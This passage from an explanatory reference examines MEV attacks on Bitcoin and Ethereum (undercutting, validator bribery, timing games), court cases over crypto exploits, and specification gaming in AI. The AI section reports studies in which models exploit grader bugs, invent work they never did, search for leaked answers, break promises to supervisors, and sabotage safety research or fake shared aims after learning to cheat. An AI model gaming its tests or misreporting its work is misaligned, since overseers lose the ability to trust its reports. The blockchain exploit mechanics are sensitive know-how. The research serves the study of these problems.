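A miner can also attract accomplices by leaving some of the money for them. Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues studied this for Bitcoin in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (2016). Bitcoin's fixed block reward halves about every four years, and once it is gone, miners will earn only users' fees. Fees build up until somebody finds a block, and the wait varies a lot, so the value of a block will too.

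Suppose the latest block collected 100 bitcoin in fees, and another 5 have arrived since. A miner can extend the chain and collect the 5, or replace the latest block, take 55 and leave 50. If the miner replaces it, the next miner sees two branches of equal length, one with 5 bitcoin waiting and the other with 50. Bitcoin's standard software builds on the block it received first, but miners can change that setting. Carlsten and colleagues use "petty compliant" for miners who choose the branch with more fees waiting but otherwise follow the rules. The attack that exploits them is called *undercutting*.

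It works even if most miners keep the standard setting. Let y be the fraction who do, and measure fees so that the average block is worth 1. A miner who always extends the chain earns 1 per block on average. An undercutter goes for whichever is larger, the waiting fees or those in the latest block. The cases where the waiting fees are larger contribute 3/4 to its average. The other cases would contribute the same, but the replacement survives only if the next miner is petty compliant. Undercutting pays if

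$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{3}{4}(1-y) > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y < \frac{2}{3}$$

Carlsten and colleagues also simulated miners who learned from experience. When the miners were very small, they undercut one another more and more aggressively. With eight large miners, less aggressive strategies won, because a large miner has a decent chance of securing its block by finding the next one too. There is also a stable outcome in which all miners deliberately leave some fees unclaimed and the backlog of transactions keeps growing.

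The model assumes that fees arrive steadily and that every block has room for all of them. Carlsten and colleagues expect limited block space to weaken undercutting but not eliminate it. Gong, Minaei and colleagues also question two of the model's simplifying assumptions in *Towards Overcoming the Undercutting Problem* (2020).

Bitcoin's fixed reward won't run out until about 2140. Daian and colleagues argued that undercutting was already a threat on Ethereum, where miners still received a fixed reward, because MEV made some blocks far more valuable than others.

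Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, looked for early signs of trouble around April 2024, when Bitcoin's block reward fell from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin. Across 100,001 blocks, Lee found no lasting rise in blocks that earned less than the best selection of public transactions would have earned. The test is indirect because a miner can fill a block normally and still use it to replace another miner's block.

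Lee also calculates that without the fixed reward, an extra gain of 0.17 per cent of a block's revenue would be enough to make miners deviate. But under Lee's formulas, that is roughly what a miner would lose by holding back a finished block for one second, which is much easier than replacing another miner's block. The percentage would be the same with the fixed reward in place.

### Reorganisations for sale

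In July 2021 the developer Edgar Aronov proposed a tool for "reorg on demand" on Ethereum. Konstantopoulos and Buterin describe it as modified mining software that would, in effect, accept bribes to reorganise the last few blocks. The security researcher Mudit Gupta called it "a 51% attack, packaged as a product", according to CryptoSlate's *Someone proposed a tool to reorg Ethereum blocks*.

Aronov told Fadilpašić, in *‘Intelectual Posturing’ Highlights Ethereum’s Extractable Value Vulnerability*, that the tool was a personal project and "doesn't exist", so miners had nothing to adopt at that point. People also argued that miners would refuse a working version. Most miners belonged to pools, which combine the power of many independent machines, and the machines' owners could leave. Michael Carter, who ran a YouTube channel about mining, thought that even the largest pool, with 33 to 40 per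 cent of Ethereum's power, would immediately lose half of that power if it tried to use such a tool. Large miners also held ether, and an attack could lower its price.

Flashbots refused to support such software, partly because reorganisations would let miners steal or reorder the bundles that searchers sent through its auction. It also pointed out that Ethereum was already preparing to replace its miners with validators. If miners attacked, developers could speed up the change and cost the miners months of income. Flashbots compared this threat to mutually assured destruction. Konstantopoulos and Buterin wanted Ethereum to make the threat credible by preparing for an emergency switch.

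The planned switch also gave miners less reason to behave. William Foxley of Compass Mining told Fadilpašić that miners had nothing to lose, and Konstantopoulos and Buterin accepted that the risk would peak just before the change. The miners left without a known attack, though it's hard to tell which of these deterrents mattered most.

### What proof of stake changed

Under *proof of stake*, Ethereum replaces the race to find blocks with voting. In each slot, a committee of about a thirty-second of all validators votes on the latest block, and the fork-choice rule follows the votes. When Konstantopoulos and Buterin wrote, a committee had 6,125 members, and an attacker with 45 per cent of all validators had about one chance in 800 trillion of controlling a majority of a given committee. Under proof of work, by comparison, a miner with 30 per cent of the computing power could replace a block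 almost one time in five.

Votes also make older blocks permanent. After two rounds of 32 slots, or about 13 minutes, a block normally becomes *final*, which requires the support of two-thirds of the stake. A conflicting block would need two-thirds as well, so validators with at least a third of the stake would have to vote for both. Their signatures would prove that they had, and the protocol would destroy part of their deposits, a penalty called *slashing*. In 2025 validators had about $115 billion at stake, so a third was about $38 billion. A time bandit who reaches back a whole day, like the one in the 2019 example, is therefore not realistic on Ethereum.

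Konstantopoulos and Buterin use illustrative scores to compare the short-term payoffs from running reorganisation software under three systems. Tendermint is a protocol that makes each block final before adding the next.

| System | Most others are honest | Many others run the software too |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | +1 | +5 |
| Ethereum's proof of stake | 0 | +5 |
| Tendermint | 0 | −100 |

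A lone miner could profit from the software, but a lone validator can't, so an attack that rewrites the blockchain's history is hard to start. Ethereum validators would still profit if they cooperated on a large scale.

*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain* shows how an attacker might obtain that cooperation. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote a smart contract that automatically pays validators for voting as a briber asks. Suppose the briber is due to propose the two blocks after a valuable one. It pays the committee to ignore the valuable block, proposes a rival to it, and pays for votes again in the next slot. Let β be the fraction of validators who take bribes. If the briber has almost no stake, the valuable block gets 2(1 − β) committees' worth of votes. The rival gets β, plus a temporary bonus of 0.4 that Ethereum gives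 to a punctual new block. The rival wins if

$$0.4 + \beta \ge 2(1-\beta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \ge 0.53$$

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate that the bribes could cost less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334. Nobody has to sign two conflicting votes, so nobody is slashed. The researchers expect that bots could one day monitor contracts that offer bribes and accept any bribe above a set amount, much as bots look for MEV today.

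Nobody has observed this proposed attack, and it requires more than half of all validators to be willing to take payment. Konstantopoulos and Buterin likewise argued that honest behaviour is stable if 51 per cent of validators have "even the slightest level of altruism or laziness". Ethereum's protection against short reorganisations may therefore depend more on most validators never bothering to change their software than on the billions at stake.

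Proof of stake also introduced a new weakness, because validators' duties are public at least 6.4 minutes in advance. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) describes how the next proposer could find the current proposer's network address and flood its connection so that it can't publish its block. The attacker could then collect the MEV from both slots without rewriting the blockchain's history.

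### Waiting instead of rewriting

A proposer can take some of its successor's MEV by publishing late. Under Ethereum's rules, proposers should release their blocks at the start of the slot, but the committee waits up to four seconds before voting. A proposer can play a *timing game* by using that delay to wait for higher bids from builders. If another second raises the best bid by 5 per cent, waiting is profitable unless it adds more than about 4.8 percentage points to the chance of losing the block.

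The extra money a proposer earns by waiting comes mostly from the next proposer, who has less time to collect orders. If every proposer waits one more second, each still gets 12 seconds' worth of MEV, but the network has less time to receive the block and vote.

*Time is Money* (2023) found that proposers could profit by delaying blocks to capture more MEV, but weren't yet doing so. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) reports that some proposers now do, and that the staking company Kiln misses the most slots. Other fast proposers have tuned their delays to limit missed slots.

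Short reorganisations still happen because a block that arrives too late can lose its place to the next one. Flashbots' *The Role of Relays in Reorgs* (2024) reports that an unusually large share of the blocks from Flashbots' own relay were involved in them. This alone doesn't show that anyone was trying to steal MEV.

### Has anybody done it?

There seems to be no documented case of a profit-driven time-bandit attack on a major blockchain. Mancino and Sevim's 2026 survey and *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) still discuss it as something miners may have an incentive to do. In the April 2023 attack on sandwich bots, a dishonest proposer substituted its own block before the network had accepted the original, so the attack did not rewrite the blockchain's history.

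Small attacks might have gone unnoticed, because a deliberate one-block reorganisation can look like an accident. In 2021 Flashbots said it was still an open question whether any of these reorganisations were malicious. A large theft would be harder to miss, because the replacement block would contain the miner's own version of a very profitable trade.

Miners had safer ways to cheat. Yaish, Stern and Zohar (2022) describe an attack on proof-of-work Ethereum that doesn't depend on MEV. A miner adjusts the timestamps on its blocks and consistently earns more than it would by mining honestly, with no risk of earning less.

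When the value that can be extracted from a system exceeds the reward for running it honestly, its operators become potential attackers. Ethereum passed that point some time ago. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* reports that validators' rewards from the transactions in blocks, including MEV, averaged more than three times their rewards for taking part in consensus. But rewriting history takes many accomplices and could reduce the value of everything the attackers own. A proposer can publish a block a second late without help or any risk of slashing, and this is the kind of cheating that has spread.

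## Is exploiting the public rules of a blockchain a crime?

A blockchain runs any valid transaction, including ones its designers never wanted. When somebody uses such a transaction to take other people's money, a court may have to decide whether it was fraud. Many crypto traders answer that "code is law", meaning that whatever the published code permits is legitimate. But Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who popularised the phrase in 1999, used it to argue that software constrains people much as law does, so the public should care who writes it.

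Most of Ethereum's community rejected the traders' view of the rules in its first big crisis. In 2016 somebody used a bug in an investment fund called The DAO to take about 3.6 million ETH. The code had run as written, but most of the community adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money. Those who refused kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

### Twelve seconds in April 2023

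Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, ran Ethereum validators. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from sandwich bots by exploiting a flaw in the MEV-Boost system, through which validators sell their blocks. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, summarises the court's account of the scheme, which went roughly like this:

1. The brothers sent eight bait transactions, which looked like ordinary purchases that a bot could sandwich.
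2. The bots put their own trades around the bait, and a builder included the sandwiches in a block.
3. The brothers' validator signed the block's header with two important fields set to zero. A relay called Ultrasound didn't check those fields and handed over the block's contents.
4. The brothers made a different block, which kept the bots' opening purchases but replaced the bait with trades of their own.

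The bots' operators counted on each sandwich running completely or not at all. But only the builders and relays enforced that condition, so a proposer who could read the block early could separate the trades.

A simplified example shows why the bots lost so much. Suppose a pool without fees holds 10,000 USDC and 10,000 units of an obscure token. The bait is an order to spend 100,000 USDC on the token that accepts almost any number of tokens in return. A bot that spends 990,000 USDC first would normally make nearly 100,000 USDC in profit, so it commits far more than the pool is worth. The brothers already own 9,900 of the tokens.

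| Step | Tokens in pool | USDC in pool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Bot spends 990,000 USDC | 100 | 1,000,000 | Bot gets 9,900 tokens |
| Brothers sell 9,900 tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 | Brothers get 990,000 USDC |

The bot now holds tokens that the pool would buy back for about 4,975 USDC. In one real trade that prosecutors showed the jury, a bot gave up $2.3 million in USDC for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu, a meme coin.

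Ethereum did punish the validator for signing two conflicting blocks by slashing its deposit. At the time, the immediate penalty on a standard deposit was 1 ETH, or about $1,800.

*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that the brothers soon afterwards disclosed a different flaw in the system under the name "Low Carb Crusader". Prosecutors indicted them in May 2024, in the first federal case of its kind.

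### Looking for a false statement

The trial took place in New York in autumn 2025. DL News described it as the latest test of "code is law" and said three traders were the alleged victims. The jurors couldn't agree. They sent the judge a note on 7 November saying they were suffering, and the case ended in a mistrial (Lee, 2025, *After Mistrial for Crypto Bros DeFi Ed Fund Proposes Amicus Brief*). On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of every charge.

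The main charge was wire fraud, which requires a *material misrepresentation*, a false statement that could influence whoever receives it. The zeroed fields were the most obvious candidate for such a statement, but Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay did not check them. Chowdhary explains that the money laundering charge then failed too, since it depended on proceeds from fraud.

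This reasoning has the odd consequence that the relay's failure to check the header's fields, which made the attack possible, also helped the defence. If the relay had checked them, the falsehood would have mattered, but the relay would have refused the header and the attack would have failed.

The bait transactions did influence the bots, and prosecutors compared the tactic to *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders while intending to cancel them. Some American courts treat spoofing as fraud because the orders give a false picture of supply and demand. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group that supported the brothers, replied that validators, unlike traders on a regulated exchange, have not agreed to rules against spoofing. Clarke similarly wrote that the transactions contained no misrepresentations and "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting ...", as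 The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports.

She called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but said that didn't make it fraud.

Clarke ruled only that the trial evidence couldn't support these charges, not that such exploits are legal. As Toon notes, she left open whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed some crime that prosecutors never charged. Another judge could disagree with her, because one trial court's rulings don't bind the next. But prosecutors can't appeal the acquittal, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that the constitutional ban on trying people twice bars appeals when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked.

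### Who decides what an honest validator does?

According to the DeFi Education Fund, prosecutors also argued more broadly that anyone who acts as a validator implicitly promises to behave as a legitimate one, and that the brothers broke this promise. This theory has some appeal, because builders hand over blocks full of valuable trades only because they expect the proposer to publish the block it signed for, and the auction would collapse if proposers routinely did otherwise. But Flashbots added relays because builders couldn't trust every proposer.

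Coin Center, a cryptocurrency research and advocacy group, objected to the theory during the trial. Its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* uses "honest" as a technical term for obeying the rules in the protocol's software. The usage comes from Bitcoin's founding paper, which calls computers that follow the rules honest nodes. Software can detect a broken rule automatically, so nobody has to examine a validator's motives. Coin Center argued that if prosecutors imposed their own code of conduct, validators would have to guess which informal expectations might later become criminal law. Norms were especially unsettled in April 2023, only seven months after Ethereum had replaced its miners with validators.

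Courts sometimes set standards that an industry hasn't adopted. In a 1930s case, an appeals court held tugboat operators responsible for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors carried them. Coin Center answers that radio use was already spreading, whereas the supposed duty of validators contradicted common practice. It adds that the tugboat case was civil, and that criminal law needs to give people clearer warning because they can go to prison. This fair-notice argument seems strong as a matter of criminal law.

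The brief's description of the protocol is less convincing. It says that the brothers broke no consensus rule, but also that the protocol slashed their validator for signing conflicting blocks. Coin Center treats slashing as a fee that validators may choose to pay. If so, the fee was about $1,800 for an attack worth $25 million, which suggests that Ethereum's developers didn't set the penalty with this kind of attack in mind.

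Coin Center also points out that nobody proposed rewriting the ledger, which the community had done after the DAO theft in 2016. This comparison doesn't support its argument much, because the DAO attacker hadn't broken Ethereum's consensus rules either. The community's response must have depended on something else, such as the amount at stake and sympathy for the victims.

The victims in 2023 received little sympathy. Coin Center stresses that the bots' owners made their money by exploiting ordinary users, a business it says "may be detestable but is also not a crime". In a post that the DeFi Education Fund cites, Vitalik Buterin wrote that if code is law, the bots and the brothers were both playing fairly, and that he was glad somebody was challenging the prosecution.

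### Mango Markets

Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who drained the exchange Mango Markets in October 2022. Mango let customers borrow against the value of their open positions, including paper profits. Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts. One account then sold futures on nearly half a billion MNGO, Mango's own token, to the other at about 4 cents each. He then bought MNGO heavily on the exchanges whose prices Mango used.

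The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Each 10-cent rise added almost $50 million to the paper profit of the account that had bought the futures. The other account lost the same amount but held only $5 million to cover it. Eisenberg used the paper profit as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other people's deposits, which he withdrew. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders, and said publicly that he had been "using the protocol as designed".

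In April 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions in May 2025. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the case had too little connection to New York. On wire fraud, the judge found too little evidence of a false statement. Mango lent automatically to anyone whose account showed enough collateral, and it had no terms that forbade what Eisenberg did.

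Toon's claim that similar reasoning overturned the charges in both cases is true only of wire fraud. Subramanian ruled on location and did not say that pushing up a token's price is lawful. The manipulation law doesn't require a lie to a particular victim, so it might suit cases like Mango better than the wire fraud law does.

### The sandwich bot that took the bait

In June 2026 the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth lost about $7.5 million to what the news site Protos calls an "approvals honeypot". An approval on Ethereum is a standing permission for another account or contract to move one's tokens. Trading programs routinely grant approvals because an exchange contract usually needs one to collect payment. The attacker apparently lured the bot into approving the wrong contract, then used the permission to take its tokens.

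A sandwich bot has only seconds to respond to a trade, so its owner can't inspect every contract first. The bot follows fixed rules about what looks profitable, and anyone who works out those rules can design a trade to satisfy them. The Peraire-Buenos had exploited the same weakness. In both cases, the attackers took advantage of the bots' rules much as the bots take advantage of users' loose price limits.

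Clarke's reasoning about the zeroed fields might not protect whoever set this trap, because the bot did act on the bait. A prosecutor would have to show that the bait amounted to a false statement, which is harder if the contract's code was public and ran as written. The bot's owner would also be a difficult witness for the prosecution, because sandwich bots make money by worsening the prices other traders get.

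### Market-abuse rules

European law depends less on finding a lie. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has banned insider dealing and market manipulation in crypto-assets since December 2024. The ban covers any crypto-asset that trades on an EU platform, or for which someone has applied for trading there, even if the transaction happens elsewhere. Manipulation includes trades that give misleading signals about supply or demand, or that hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader had a legitimate reason.

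Eisenberg's purchases would fit that description fairly well, but a sandwich is less clear. The bot's first purchase does raise the price artificially for the victim, but its owner could reply that the trades are real and based on public information. The rules on insider dealing fit even less well when the victim's order is in the public mempool, because inside information has to be non-public. They fit better when someone handling a customer's private order trades ahead of it, as a dishonest stockbroker might. Useful arbitrage should raise few problems under either set of rules.

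MiCA also requires firms that professionally arrange or execute crypto trades to watch for and report signs of abuse, including signs in how the blockchain reaches agreement. This wording can cover MEV, but it's unclear whether an independent searcher or validator counts as such a firm. Even if one does, a regulator may struggle to identify the person behind an anonymous address.

Outside the EU, economists at the Bank for International Settlements argued in 2022 that MEV can resemble brokers illegally trading ahead of their customers. The comparison works best for a builder or relay that receives orders in confidence, since a searcher reading the public mempool has no customers.

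### What courts can add

People who write company contracts can leave gaps, because a court will later ask what the parties meant. Under the two New York rulings, blockchain designers can rely on courts much less to fill gaps in their rules. Both judges looked for a false statement or a rule the defendant had accepted, found neither, and declined to infer a rule from the system's evident purpose.

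Designers could respond by writing terms of use. A relay could require validators to agree to publish the blocks they sign for, and a lending platform could forbid customers to manipulate its price feed. A prosecutor could then cite an explicit promise. But this works only where somebody controls access. Anyone can call a smart contract without visiting a website or accepting terms, and a relay that vetted its validators would give up some of the openness that MEV-Boost was meant to preserve.

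Other criminal charges remain possible. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, drained two decentralised exchanges in 2022, one of them with a flash loan. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and received a three-year sentence in 2024. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on whether feeding unexpected inputs to a public smart contract counts as hacking. The DeFi Education Fund argues that prosecutors shouldn't use wire fraud charges to avoid the limits Congress and the courts have placed on the computer-crime law, which suggests that the next dispute may be over those limits.

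The threat of prosecution probably deters some people anyway. The Peraire-Buenos spent two and a half years under indictment before their acquittal, and a jury convicted Eisenberg before a judge cleared him of the charges. But the threat is unreliable against attackers who are anonymous or live abroad, and prosecution comes too late to protect the system. Relay operators fixed the flaw in MEV-Boost within days of the attack, more than three years before Clarke ruled on the case.

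## How far is MEV like specification gaming by AI systems?

The defendants in those cases used code in ways its designers never wanted. AI models similarly exploit the tests and scores that people train them with. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended result.

Many examples come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a *grader* (usually a program) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, researchers often call it *reward hacking*. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles collecting points and never finished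 the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball and so appeared to a human judge to have grabbed it.

### Cheating on tests

Unlike the boat, which had no information about whether people wanted it to finish, recent language models usually know what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, although the same models disavowed such cheating when asked about it.

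*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want. In one, a model had several written tasks to complete, but the file for one task was empty. The grader checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, a customer-service model could improve its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time, Grok 4 the most and the Claude models the least.

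They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the model gamed its instructions more often after the training, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat on it.

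Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. People had already solved these tasks, and a project's later history normally contains the solution. Gui removed that history and blocked internet access, but nearly all the models still searched for the answer, first in the project's records and then elsewhere on the computer. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly searched for it, and its one flagged search was probably a normal part of the task. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut from training tasks that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only finished models, so it can't confirm how they acquired the habit.

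### A measure that becomes a target

A grader's score stands in for good work, much as a blockchain's rules stand in for what their designers wanted. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The price in an AMM was a reasonable guide to what collateral was worth until lenders used it to decide how much to lend, which gave borrowers a reason to distort it. Passing a set of tests is likewise decent evidence that a program works, but it becomes weaker evidence once training rewards a model for passing them.

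More search makes the problem worse. Suppose one candidate program in a thousand passes every test by cheating, and no honest candidate passes them all. If a developer tries *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a cheat is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

That is about 1 per cent with 10 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The same tests become almost useless for choosing a program as the number of candidates grows.

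One way to detect this is to keep some tests secret. *SpecBench* (2026) has coding agents build whole systems of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, and compares their results on visible tests with their results on hidden ones. A large gap suggests that the agent tried to pass the visible tests instead of meeting the specification.

The evidence that individual models game more when they think longer is weaker than this arithmetic might suggest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as often without reasoning as with it. MIRI reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often, although the models' hacks have become more sophisticated.

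In both fields, closing one gap can lead exploiters to look for another. Attackers with flash loans have turned from price feeds to errors in program logic, and the models in Gui's experiment searched the rest of the computer after finding nothing in the project's records. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, gaming fell to almost nothing in a sales task but only slightly in coding tasks. They point out that a real developer wouldn't know every exploit to forbid. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploits in 21 games, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting didn't predict what it would do in another, so developers can't safely generalise from one kind of test.

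### Whose purpose?

Behaviour counts as specification gaming only if it defeats someone's intention. MEV includes any profit from choosing or ordering transactions, whether or not it defeats anyone's intention. A model's developer can usually say what a test was for, but Ethereum's users, validators and developers want different things, and the judge in the Peraire-Bueno case noted that Ethereum has no terms of use.

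Only some MEV is therefore a good comparison for specification gaming. A trader who borrows against an inflated token price defeats the obvious purpose of asking for collateral. A sandwich attack is a less clear case. The user sets a price limit to protect against ordinary market movements, and the bot pushes the price towards that limit, but the user did agree to that price. Arbitrage between an AMM and an outside exchange doesn't fit at all, since the AMM's design relies on somebody doing it.

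Arbitrage has no obvious equivalent among the AI cases. An invented summary of a missing article is worthless to the person who asked for it. A hack can expose a flaw in a test, but that helps only if somebody notices the flaw and fixes it.

### Following the money and following the grader

A bot's owner builds it to make money and will usually switch it off when it no longer does. AI developers don't normally ask a model to game its tests. The tendency emerges in training, so they have to work out whether the model has learned a narrow trick for one kind of test or something closer to a general policy of doing whatever earns a high score. Either can be impossible to tell apart from honest work as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

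Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader rewarded and what somebody else preferred. One copy might learn that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while another learned the reverse. If the model's style changed to match what the documents said the grader rewarded, it was following the grader.

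Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots favored the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them. The trend was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could break the promise to finish its task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

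| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was much more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so other models may develop differently.

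A model that tries to satisfy its grader resembles a trading bot in that both change their behaviour according to the reward they expect. But the model's expectations come from training and can be wrong. The newsletter EHO Musings quotes an account, apparently OpenAI's, of agents that tried to pass a check they wrongly assumed the grader would make, which didn't improve their scores. A trading bot that spent money on a nonexistent opportunity would soon show a loss, and its owner would fix the bot.

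### Competition without a market

Competing bots bid away much of their profit to whoever orders the transactions. A model in training has no rival that can outbid it for its reward, but its own attempts often compete with one another. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward *r* with the group's average:

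$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while an eighth cheats and scores 1. The cheating attempt gets an *A* of about 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38, so the next round will contain more cheating. Once all eight cheat, every reward equals the average and training no longer favors cheating, but the model goes on doing it.

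A market exploit becomes less profitable for each bot as others discover it, whereas in this kind of training a successful exploit becomes more frequent until it is the model's normal behaviour. In the experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat were cheating on nearly every attempt by the end of training.

MEV bots are also much easier for outsiders to study than AI systems. A blockchain records every trade completed on it, while AI companies keep most of their training records private. Even a complete transcript might not reveal why a model did something. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, which used a monitor of the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written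 reasoning mentioned grading. Models also sometimes recognise a test and adjust their answers. Published rates of gaming are therefore harder to trust than a count of sandwich attacks, though MEV researchers can't see trades on private exchanges.

### Permission during training

Ethereum's developers responded to MEV partly by giving extraction an official channel. Some AI developers have tried what looks like the same thing, telling a model during training that it may cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. In one version, they added an instruction asking for such programs. When they removed the instruction after training, this model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same examples without it. The technique also reduced unwanted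 behaviour, including flattery and abusive replies, in three other settings.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similarly sharp split in two small models trained by reinforcement learning. They cheated on nearly every attempt when the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never when it didn't.

Anthropic tested permission against a more serious problem in November 2025. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, set out how Anthropic's experiment worked:

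1. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that were open to those cheats.
3. Once it had learned to cheat, they tested it on tasks that had nothing to do with the original ones.

The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Anthropic then repeated the training with an instruction that described cheating as acceptable. These models also cheated on the coding tasks, but their bad behaviour did not spread to other situations.

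Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Llama 3.3, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail and cheating would be rewarded. They then ran several tests, including ones that gave the models opportunities to blackmail somebody or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat without permission behaved worse than before. Models whose instructions said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

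The grader rewarded cheating equally with or without permission, so the difference must come from what the model learned about its own behaviour. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to ignore what people want in general, while one that cheats with permission can learn that it was following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly explains the effect as a change in which prompts the model associates with the behaviour.

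An MEV auction works differently because it changes what extraction costs and earns. Flashbots' auction let searchers lose a bid without paying for it and made sandwich attacks safer to carry out. Announcing that sandwich attacks were acceptable would not have affected a bot already programmed to make them. In AI training, the intervention consists entirely of telling the model that the behavior is acceptable. (The comparison is this reference's own.) The record of MEV auctions is therefore not evidence about whether permission during AI training is wise, and success with permission in training is not a reason to auction sandwich attacks.

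Permission doesn't always work in training either. Jose and Stastny tried to give it in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. (Højmark and colleagues also relied on invented documents, but they measured the immediate effect on behaviour, which is a less demanding test than controlling what a model learns later.)

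Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduced Anthropic's work with open models and found no clear benefit from giving permission to cheat. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but bad behaviour spread inconsistently, so there was less of it for permission to prevent. They trained only once with each version of the instructions, so this is weak evidence against the technique.

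*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying limit. Models trained with permission looked safe on standard questions but could behave badly when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. Training a model on its own answers, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers trained their models on fixed examples, not with reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's models may not have the same weakness. Still, a developer who checks only standard questions could miss it.

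### Which inferences are sound?

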